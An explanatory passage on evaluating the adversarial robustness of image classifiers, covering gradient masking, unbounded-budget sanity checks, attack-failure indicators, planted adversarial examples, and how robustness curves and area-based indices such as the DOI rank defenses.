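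The cause was a rounding problem in the softmax function, which turns the network's two scores into probabilities. Each score z becomes e^z divided by the sum of both exponentials. For one image, the scores were 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "blank", so the probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The computation rounded it to exactly 0, and the probability of "filled" to exactly 1.

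The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Here that is (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), so the gradient is also zero at every earlier layer and at the image. A similar-looking image had scores of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave "blank" a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The resulting gradient is tiny but still enough for an L-infinity attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The attack can't move the first image because an exact zero has no sign.

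This would explain the flat curve, since an image that the attack never changes stays correctly classified at every budget. In a separate test of the same network with PGD, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for 179 of 1,000 bubbles, close to the share still classified correctly under MIM.

The remedy replaced cross-entropy with a version of the DLR loss. The original DLR loss divides by a gap involving the third-highest score, which doesn't exist with two classes, so the new version uses only the gap between the two scores. For the image above, the gap is 97.8. Its derivatives with respect to the scores are 1 and −1 (the order depends on the sign convention), however confident the network is. *Busting the Paper Ballot* tested this loss with APGD and left its use with MIM to future work. The table shows accuracy under APGD for three networks whose training data included artificial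 marks near the borderline between filled and blank.

| Network | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | Score gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN | Score gap | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
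| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | Score gap | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

Under cross-entropy, SimpleCNN's accuracy levels off at 50%, the chance level, probably because the attack succeeds on the blank bubbles and gets stuck on the filled ones, rather than because large perturbations reduce the network to guessing. In the separate PGD test, 498 of 500 filled bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, and none of the blank ones did. With the new loss, accuracy fell to zero at 32/255.

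The full evaluation covered six kinds of model, each trained on two data sets. At a perturbation size of 255/255, five of the twelve models kept some accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, and one ResNet-20 kept 100%. All twelve fell to zero when the attack used the score gap instead.

### Success must grow with the budget

A true robustness curve never rises, so an attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows. In the table above, ResNet-20's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rises from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. Even without the better loss, the result at 4/255 proves that robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most 16.8%.

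Athalye and colleagues also expect a much larger budget to bring a much higher success rate. This does not always hold, because a true curve can be flat over a range that contains no image's minimum adversarial distance, as between 12/255 and 20/255 in the earlier example with ten images. But with thousands of images, a long flat stretch well above zero accuracy is unusual enough to investigate.

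Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) published such a check in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*. Their defense adds a second network that learns to correct the wrong labels that attacks cause. They attacked the combined system on CIFAR-10 with 40-step PGD.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of previous survivors lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.83% | |
| 16/255 | 26.59% | 41% |
| 32/255 | 14.66% | 45% |
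| 64/255 | 8.12% | 45% |
| Unbounded | 0% | 100% |

Each doubling of the budget removed a little under half of the remaining correct answers. If that pattern had continued, about 2.5% would have been left at 255/255. A steady decline therefore doesn't guarantee that a curve reaches zero, and the unbounded attack was a separate test.

Gomes's results show that the slope of the accuracy curve can reveal problems that the endpoint does not. He tested eleven published defenses with PGD at 8/255 and 16/255. Nine lost between 26 and 34 percentage points when the perturbation size doubled. Adversarial Interpolation lost only 3.5 points, from 73.5% to 70.0%, and Feature Scatter lost 6, from 67.5% to 61.5%. AutoAttack then reduced both to 39.0% at 8/255, so PGD had overestimated their accuracy by 34.5 and 28.5 points. For the other nine, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack was between 1 and 8 points.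 Feature Scatter's accuracy had fallen to 0% under the unbounded attack, so only the small drop between 8/255 and 16/255 indicated a problem.

One-step attacks can even produce curves in which accuracy rises with perturbation size. Gomes adversarially trained a network on one-step examples with a budget of 16/255. It classified 71.0% of unaltered images correctly, but 77.0% under a one-step attack at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255. PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to zero at 8/255.

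### Testing at budgets that nobody defends

One objection is that no one expects a classifier to withstand such large changes. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) say in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that even at 32/255, attacks on CIFAR-10 images often change what a person sees, so robustness there is "not of practical relevance". If an attack makes a picture of a ship look like a dog, the classifier should label it "dog" rather than "ship".

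This is a good reason not to rank defenses by their accuracy at 255/255, but that budget can still be used to test an attack. Addepalli and colleagues themselves raised the budget of a seven-step PGD attack until their network's accuracy reached zero on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. They did this to check for gradient masking and judged the defense by its accuracy at 8/255 and 16/255.

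An attack that succeeds at a budget of 1 doesn't refute a defense's claim of robustness at 8/255, because the larger budget is outside the defense's threat model. But an attack that fails at a budget of 1 has missed adversarial examples that certainly exist, so its failure to find any at 8/255 is weak evidence that there are none.

The accuracy measured at the smaller budget may still be right. In the ballot results, cross-entropy failed badly on VGG-16 at 255/255, but at every smaller budget it gave almost the same accuracy as the better loss. For ResNet-20, however, the measured accuracy at 16/255 was 64.7% when the true value was zero. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart without repairing the attack and measuring again.

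An attack may fail for a simpler reason than gradient masking. If its steps are too few or too small to use the whole perturbation budget, it can't turn a black pixel white even with perfect gradients. An evaluator should rule this out before attributing the failure to the defense.

Minimum-norm attacks have no limit on perturbation size, so they fail the unbounded test on any image for which they find no adversarial example. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), which introduced Brendel and Bethge's attack, reports that two older attacks often failed this way on defended models in L0 and L1. The new attack succeeded on close to 100% of images for every model, but it starts from a misclassified image, so it has an adversarial example before its search begins. Its success rate is therefore little evidence of how well the search works, and Carlini and colleagues recommend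 reporting the distances found by unbounded attacks instead.

When an evaluation combines several attacks, each one needs its own unbounded test. If the evaluation keeps the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, a single attack that starts from misclassified images can bring the combined accuracy curve to zero, even if every gradient attack failed.

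## What a curve that reaches zero does not show

A curve that reaches zero does not show that the attack is strong at small budgets, although a curve that levels off above zero at the full budget does show that the attack is failing. An attack that succeeds on every image at a budget of 1 may still miss most of the adversarial examples within 8/255, where there are far fewer to find.

### A smooth curve that is wrong

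Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, and each of the 90 has an adversarial example at an L-infinity distance of 2/255. True robust accuracy is therefore zero from 2/255 onward. Within a radius r of each of these images, the loss is piecewise constant, with zero gradient on each piece. Beyond r, the loss is smooth, and its gradient leads to other adversarial examples less than 1/255 farther out. The radii run from 2/255 to 31/255 in steps of 1/255, with three images at each radius.

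PGD starts from a random point within the budget. If the budget is no larger than r, that point lies on the staircase and PGD can't move. The adversarial examples at 2/255 fill too little space for the starting point to hit one by chance. If the budget is larger than r, the starting point almost certainly lies beyond r, because the largest of 3,072 random changes is nearly always close to the budget. The gradient then leads PGD to an error. PGD therefore fails on exactly the images whose r is at least as large as the budget.

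| Budget (in 1/255) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 90% | 84% | 72% | 48% | 24% | 0% |
| True robust accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured curve falls steadily and reaches zero at 32/255, but it is 72 points too high at 8/255. Its slope also looks ordinary, because it loses 24 points between 8/255 and 16/255, close to the 26 to 34 points that most of the published defenses in Gomes's tests lost.

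Gomes measured a milder case in a real network, trained with a limit on the size of the gradients used to update its weights. PGD reduced accuracy to 11.5% at 8/255, 4.0% at 16/255 and 0% with no limit on perturbation size. AutoAttack reduced it to 0% already at 8/255.

### Thirteen defenses and their large-budget results

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defenses from three leading machine learning conferences. Most of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense, but stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of all 13. In some cases a large-budget test had already shown a sign of trouble, and in others such a test could not have helped.

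One defense combined several networks using error-correcting codes. In its developers' published sweep, accuracy was still nearly 40% at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image gray. The developers called the falling curve "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues considered it a clear sign of gradient masking. They traced the masking to a numerically unstable series of logarithms and exponentials. After they bypassed these operations and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

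Two other evaluations had similar warning signs. One was of a classifier based on generative models, where the developers' attacks left accuracy above zero at perturbation sizes of 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10. The other was of a defense that detected attacks on speech recognition by transcribing part of a recording and comparing the result with the full transcript. Its developers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. The new attack always succeeded, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

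k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. The paper that introduced this defense includes no curve, which, according to Tramèr and colleagues, made gradient masking harder to spot. Their attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16% at a perturbation size of 8/255.

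The attack used to test a defense called Ensemble Diversity stopped too early, and a sweep would probably not have exposed this. The defense's developers ran PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Such steps can cross the whole permitted region at any budget, and Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the defense likely to mask gradients. At a budget of 0.01, the developers reported 48.4% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced it to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the runs and adding Brendel and Bethge's attack brought it to zero.

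Asymmetrical adversarial training had passed an unbounded test. This defense trains a detector for each class, and one version rejects an image unless the detector for the predicted class accepts it. The developers ran an unbounded attack on the detectors and obtained recognizable images of the target classes, which suggested that the gradients were sound. However, their attack on the full defense tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, although it needed to fool only one. This matters little when the perturbation size is unlimited but a great deal at 8/255. An attack aimed at one wrong class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

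Tramèr and colleagues do not mention a sweep in their accounts of the other seven defenses. The faults they found in those seven cases included a version of PGD that omitted the sign of the gradient and attacks that did not average over a defense's random choices.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defense that needed no adversarial training. It gives the network noisy copies of each image at four resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, normalizes the layers' scores and then takes a middle or high-ranking score for each class instead of the average, so that no single layer can dominate. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

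They also swept the L-infinity budget to compare CrossMax with other combining rules, but they did so on ensembles of ten separate networks. For the defense itself, they showed that optimizing an image toward a chosen class produced a recognizable picture of it. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, considered this perhaps the most convincing evidence for the defense. If an unbounded attack works so well, gradient masking seems unlikely.

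Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its released code and measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. They then computed adversarial examples on a version that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, and tested them on the real defense. They also averaged gradients over up to 100 random draws and took more attack steps. Their best attacks reduced accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 images from each. A sweep ending at zero would probably have added to the false confidence in the defense, since the gradients worked for large perturbations.

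The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report contained the opposite error. Their attack ran in several stages, and each stage's budget was measured from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a perturbation could be as large as k × 8/255. Fort found the bug, which is of a kind that can push a measured curve below the true one. A correct attack never does this. Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

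### A front end with near-record accuracy

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa documented an extreme case of gradient masking in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024). They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The combined network is fully differentiable, and a shortcut connection carries the image past the front end's layers, a design that normally helps gradients flow.

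A CIFAR-10 network built this way classified 91% of unaltered images correctly and 88% under 50-step PGD at 8/255. BPDA, which left the front end out of the gradient computation, reduced accuracy to 0%. Square Attack reduced it to 1%, so the full AutoAttack would have shown that this network was not robust.

Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks and chose one at random for each query, which made Square Attack much less effective. One of these ensembles kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack's methods for randomized models plus Square Attack, compared with 71.1% for the best RobustBench entry they cite. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 1%. Another ensemble, which used adversarially trained classifiers, scored 90.8% under the same AutoAttack methods but only 18.2% when the attack bypassed the front ends.

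A sweep did help in this case. Boytsov and colleagues plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and found that accuracy fell slowly for networks with the front end and stayed above zero even at a budget of 1. It fell much faster for adversarially trained networks without the front end.

### Planting adversarial examples at the claimed budget

The unbounded test works because the evaluator knows that adversarial examples exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, create the same certainty at the budget for which a defense claims robustness. For each test image x, their test modifies the classifier as follows:

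1. Sample some points well inside the permitted region around x, and others on its boundary, at distance exactly ε.
2. Run all the points through the network up to its last layer and record the outputs.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two classes, and train it to label x and the inner points 0 and the boundary points 1.
4. Check that the new layer labels every sampled point correctly. If it does, each boundary point is an adversarial example for x within the budget.
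5. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

An attack that often fails in this test is too weak to support a claim of robustness at ε. The test also tries random points, about as many as the attack makes queries. If they succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if it does much better than random search at those settings.

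Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defenses, with a pass mark of 95%, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and the failed tests led Zimmermann and colleagues to break the other two. One of the original attacks had found planted examples for only 4% of images, because the evaluation code let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 100% and reduced the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

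The test can miss flawed evaluations, as it did in two cases. In one, the attack code was sound, but the evaluators had given it the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones. On images that the classifier already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't reveal this error because the modified network labels every test image correctly. In the other evaluation, which was of Feature Scatter, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Feature Scatter's accuracy had also reached zero under Gomes's unbounded PGD, so neither test exposed the problem.

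A detector requires two versions of the test. In the first, the attack must find planted examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector may still pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in the second, the attack must find planted examples that the detector rejects. An adequate attack must pass both.

The method assumes that the last layer is linear, so other designs need their own version. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" and got a pass rate of 60%. The test thus revealed a possible problem at 8/255 that the unbounded attack had not.

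### Indicators of attack failure

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) monitor the attack as it runs. They define six indicators, each of which corresponds to a particular failure and a remedy.

| Failure | What the indicator detects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient at the image is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | The loss differs by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
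| Implementation error | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point |
| Unfinished optimization | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Non-adaptive attack | The result fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
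| Bad local minimum | An unbounded attack fails | A different loss |

The unbounded test is the last of the six, and the other five work at the claimed budget. The first test would expose the invented classifier, because its gradient is exactly zero at each of the 90 correctly classified images. It would miss a version whose steps sloped slightly in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to correct the evaluations of seven defenses, and found that the claims for six more models from a widely used benchmark might be unreliable. They also found that the PGD implementations in four popular libraries returned the last point even when the attack had passed through an adversarial example earlier. The fifth and sixth failures are easier to detect than to repair, since someone has to design a new loss for the defense. They compare their method to software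 testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none. Likewise, a different attack may still succeed when no indicator is triggered.

### Measuring the degree of masking

Gomes proposes metrics that measure how severe gradient masking is, rather than giving a pass or fail. One of the two most successful is the cosine similarity between a one-step perturbation and a PGD perturbation, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. A low value means the gradient at the image poorly predicts where PGD ends up.

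At 8/255, nine published CIFAR-10 defenses without other signs of masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation had the lowest scores among the published defenses, at 0.48 and 0.45. The metric uses only a one-step attack and ten steps of PGD, so it takes much less compute than AutoAttack.

A low score alone does not mean that the measured accuracy is too high. Three undefended networks scored between 0.06 and 0.29, although PGD reduced all three to 0% accuracy at 8/255 and so did not overestimate their robustness. The scores also vary with architecture, so an evaluator first needs a reference value from a trusted robust model of the same kind. Gomes notes that the metrics are based on intuition and experiments, not theory.

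### When a curve stops above zero for other reasons

A curve may stop above zero because the evaluator stopped raising the budget. In the earlier example with ten images, a grid that ended at 16/255 would leave accuracy at 10%, because the last image has a minimum adversarial distance of 20/255. A larger budget would bring accuracy to zero. The invented classifier's measured curve would end at 48% on the same grid, and extending it until it reached zero would not make the measurement at 8/255 more accurate.

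Randomness in the classifier can also keep accuracy slightly above zero. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the generative classifier on MNIST, each adversarial example worked about 90% of the time. The model also misclassified unaltered images in up to 10% of attempts, because its scores depended on only ten random samples per class. To test whether this randomness explained the attack's failures, they fixed the samples. Clean accuracy did not change, and the attack succeeded on every image.

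The argument that accuracy can't exceed one class's share at a budget of 0.5 fails if the classifier may refuse to answer and the evaluator counts a refusal on an attacked image as a success for the defense. The argument assumes that the classifier must label a uniform gray image, but a detector can reject that image or a hybrid of two photographs. Accuracy can therefore be well above 10% at this budget, even under a perfect attack.

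At the full budget, an attacker can still succeed by replacing the image with another photograph. If accuracy remains above zero there, a likely reason is that the attack ignores the detector and keeps producing images the detector rejects.

### Checklists and pools of attacks

Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their checklist, which include extending the curve until attacks succeed on every image, are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They ask researchers to consider each item in the context of the particular defense rather than follow the list blindly. An evaluator can measure accuracy at 8/255 correctly without testing any larger budget. That measurement can also be badly wrong when the curve reaches zero.

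Running many attacks doesn't remove the problem if they all depend on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own pool. On the invented classifier, every attack in such a pool might stop just beyond the radius r. The best known curve would then show 72% at 8/255, and an attack that matched it would have an AOI of 100%. Scionis and colleagues note that evaluators can add black-box attacks to the pool, because the method needs only the distance each attack finds for each image.

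## Comparing classifiers whose curves cross

Even with perfect attacks, two robustness curves may not show which classifier is more robust. In a given norm, classifier A dominates classifier B if A's curve is never below B's and is above it at some budgets. Accuracy at any budget, the median distance and the area under the curve are then all at least as high for A as for B, because raising a curve can't lower any of them.

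If the curves of classifiers A and B differ and neither classifier dominates the other, the curves cross. A is more accurate at some budgets and B at others, so their ranking depends on the budget chosen. Two summaries that never rank a classifier above one that dominates it can rank A and B in opposite orders only if the curves cross.

### Crossings on CIFAR-10

Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, by running PGD on the full test set. The table shows the robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) of the four robustly trained networks. KW is the provable training method that Dong and colleagues call Convex. MMR+AT combines adversarial training with a penalty that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, and MMR-UNIV uses such a penalty for L1 and L-infinity together.

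| L-infinity budget | Adversarial training | KW | MMR+AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255, the third lowest at 4/255 and the highest at 8/255. All three budgets are ordinary choices, since papers typically test CIFAR-10 models at up to 10/255. Adversarial training is last at 8/255 by only one percentage point, and a stronger attack on MMR-UNIV could erase that gap. But it also goes from 5 points ahead of KW at 1/255 to 19 points behind at 8/255. Four of the six pairs of networks change order somewhere in the table.

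KW has a lower error than MMR-UNIV at all three budgets, but that alone doesn't rule out their curves crossing between budgets. Error never falls as the budget grows, so KW must have the lower error throughout an interval if its error at the upper end is below MMR-UNIV's at the lower end. This holds between 4/255 and 8/255 (73% for KW against 74% for MMR-UNIV) but not between 1/255 and 4/255 (57% against 54%). Testing more budgets between 1/255 and 4/255 could show whether KW leads throughout that interval too.

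Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy curves of PGD adversarial training and TRADES cross. TRADES is a variant that trains a network to classify unaltered images correctly and to keep its predictions stable when an attack perturbs them. Under white-box L-infinity attacks, TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. Under the basic iterative method at 8/255 (about 0.031), TRADES also led, 56.8% to 48.3%, so a test at that budget alone would miss the reversal.

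They also saw classifiers change order at a fixed perturbation size when the attack ran for more steps. The attack causes this kind of reversal, because true robust accuracy doesn't depend on how long an attack runs.

### Rankings that alternate at will

Even when classifiers are tested at several budgets, their ranking can depend on which budgets are chosen. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers for which the first classifier has lower error at every budget on one list and the second has lower error at every budget on the other.

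A small example needs only inputs that are single numbers. Classifier A gives label 0 to everything below −10 and label 1 to the rest, and classifier B does the same with a boundary at +10. The test set has ten inputs:

- Class 0: −19, −13.5, −13.5, −11.5 and −11.5
- Class 1: 10.5, 12.5, 12.5, 19 and 19

Both classifiers label all ten inputs correctly. A's boundary is 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 9 away from the class 0 inputs but more than 20 away from every class 1 input, so at small budgets an attacker can fool A only on class 0. An attacker can fool B only on class 1, where the distances are 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 9 and 9.

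| Budget | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | A |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | B |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | A |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | B |

Adding two class 1 inputs at 14.5 would put A ahead again at a budget of 5, and each further change of lead would take two more inputs.

However, the more often the lead changes, the smaller the leads must be. Each time it changes, the lower of the two accuracies falls by at least the size of the new lead. If the lead alternates across ten budgets, the curves must therefore be within 10 points of each other at one or more of them. Frequent reversals between real classifiers can only involve small differences, whereas two curves that cross once can differ widely on both sides of the crossing.

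Few papers have tested enough budgets to notice either kind. In the survey by Risse and colleagues, 12 papers used a single budget, five used a handful, and five covered a wide range. Three of the last five studied randomized smoothing, which produces a certified radius for each image anyway. Only one paper measured a full curve experimentally without using randomization.

### Rank changes among 30 defenses

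Scionis and colleagues ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation budgets. In L2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places across these budgets. In L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models changed rank by at least two places.

These counts give a near-tie the same weight as a wide gap. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%. The best of the five classifies only 16 more of the 1,000 test images correctly than the worst, so a very small change in accuracy could move a model past several others.

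Some reversals are much larger. The CIFAR-10 model C19 was trained against L-infinity perturbations, while C9 was trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together. At an L2 budget of 0.5, C19 has 70.3% accuracy under the 12,000-query attack ensemble, compared with 58.9% for C9. C9 is more accurate at larger budgets, and the total area under its curve is slightly greater.

### The Defense Optimality Index

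Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under their curves, which avoids choosing a perturbation budget. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides the area under a model's curve by the area under the defense frontier, the best curve obtainable from a pool of models. To build the frontier, they find the size of the smallest perturbation that fools each model on each image, then keep the largest of these values for each image. The frontier is therefore the curve of a hypothetical classifier that is as robust on each image as the best model for that image.

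Suppose the pool contains two classifiers, A and B, and the test set has five images. The distances are in units of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Area (mean distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 16 | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| Frontier | 10 | 9 | 16 | 18 | 7 | 12 |

The DOI is 9/12 = 75% for A and 10/12 = 83% for B. At a budget of 8/255, A is 80% accurate and B only 40%, but B has the higher DOI because it withstands very large perturbations on two images. The frontier can lie above both curves. Between 9/255 and 10/255, A and B each classify two images correctly, but the frontier includes three, because only A is correct on image 1, only B is correct on image 3, and both are correct on image 4.

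On real models, the index changes the order near the top of both L-infinity rankings. The table uses the 12,000-query ensemble, with ranks in parentheses.

| Model | Data set and budget | Accuracy at that budget | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 67.9% (1) | 83.8% (2) |
| C19 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 67.8% (2) | 83.7% (3) |
| C6 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.7% (3) | 87.7% (1) |
| I3 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 54.1% (1) | 75.0% (4) |
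| I9 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 54.0% (2) | 83.9% (1) |
| I10 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 53.1% (3) | 82.0% (2) |
| I4 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 51.3% (4) | 79.5% (3) |

At 4/255, I3 correctly classifies one more image in 1,000 than I9, but it scores almost nine points lower on the index. Even the best CIFAR-10 model, C6, is 12 points below the frontier, so other models in the pool withstand larger perturbations than it does on some images.

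The ranking by DOI depends little on the amount of computation. It was identical with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image in six of the eight combinations of norm and data set. In the other two, the only differences were a tie and some small swaps at 4,000 queries.

### Objections to ranking by area

The area under the curve gives every budget equal weight, whether or not it matters in practice. In the example, B's higher index comes entirely from perturbations above 10/255. If the area were computed only up to 10/255, A would have 9 and B 7.2. A user who expects no perturbations larger than 8/255 should choose A, despite its lower index.

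The distortion can influence which methods researchers develop. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing and found that seven claimed the best results to date based on a higher average certified radius, even though their accuracy was not higher at every radius. They also compared the certified accuracy of several training methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows three of these methods at a noise level of 0.5, with radii in L2. Gaussian training adds random noise to the training images, and CAT-RS has the highest average certified radius of the earlier methods.

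| Training method | Average radius | Accuracy at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

Sun and colleagues designed the last method to exploit the average. Partway through training, it discards images that the network usually misclassifies under noise, then shows the easiest remaining images more often. This gave the highest average radius of any method they tested, although plain Gaussian training is more than nine points more accurate at radius 0. The newer methods do improve accuracy at large radii, so Sun and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each radius. They also propose a form of dominance for comparisons that should hold however many noisy copies the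 certification uses. One model dominates another if, for every threshold from 50% to 100%, there are more images on which it classifies at least that share of noisy copies correctly.

One way to compare areas under the curves without counting irrelevant budgets is to ignore the part of each curve where the classifier is no longer useful. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) counts the area only up to the budget at which accuracy falls below a chosen threshold τ. Its example is a machine that sorts mail by reading handwriting. If an error rate above 5% costs more than the machine saves, it makes no difference whether a large perturbation raises the rate to 30% or 60%.

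They tested the measure on CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 perturbations of different sizes. With τ at 70%, a network trained at a budget of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained at larger budgets. The networks trained at larger budgets gained accuracy mainly where it was already below 70%, and lost some accuracy where it was above 70%. An area that included everything above chance level would have favored the larger training budgets.

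Using a threshold still requires a choice, though, and that choice can change which classifier scores higher. In the example with five images, A scores 8.6 and B 5.6 when τ is 70%, but A scores 9.0 and B 9.6 when τ is 40%. McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default τ based on the number of classes. For ten classes it is 25%, far below the 70% in their own experiment. B also scores higher than A in the example when τ is 25%.

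The more general formula weights each budget by the probability of encountering a perturbation of that size. This works better for natural disturbances such as bad weather, whose frequency can be measured, than for attacks, because an attacker allowed a budget of 8/255 has no reason to stop at 2/255.

A second objection is that the DOI depends on the pool of models. Suppose a third classifier joins A and B and withstands perturbations up to 27/255 on image 5, without beating them on the others. The frontier's area rises from 12 to 16, and the indices fall to 56% for A and 63% for B, although neither classifier has changed. The order of A and B can't change, because both areas are divided by the same number. Within one norm and test set, ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by mean minimum distance. Scionis and colleagues deal with the scores' dependence on the pool by publishing a fixed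 pool for later comparisons.

Cinà and colleagues also caution that areas are not comparable when clean accuracy differs. A model that classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly, with a mean distance of 6/255 on those images, has the same area as one with 60% and 9/255. Their aim is to compare attacks, so for them the difference in clean accuracy is a nuisance. For someone choosing a classifier, errors on unaltered images should count, but the area fixes their weight relative to robustness. Reporting clean accuracy separately lets the user choose that weight.

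### The case for one fixed budget

A robustness claim is precise enough to refute when it specifies a perturbation budget, which is why Carlini and colleagues insist on a stated threat model. If a defense's developers claim 60% accuracy at 8/255, an attack that reduces accuracy to 50% at that budget proves them wrong. Low accuracy at 32/255 does not. The area under the accuracy curve combines results from both budgets, so a smaller area need not refute the claim either.

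*RobustBench* applies the same reasoning to its leaderboard by testing models under the threat models that their developers used in training. It criticizes an earlier benchmark for ignoring those threat models and for using excessively large perturbations. The perturbation budgets in *RobustBench* follow conventions in the literature and are meant to be small enough to keep the true label the same.

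Shared budgets also let results from different papers be collected on one leaderboard. *RobustBench* launched with more than 120 evaluations that used the same attacks and budgets. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each model and invite others to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. It also flags a model if the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks.

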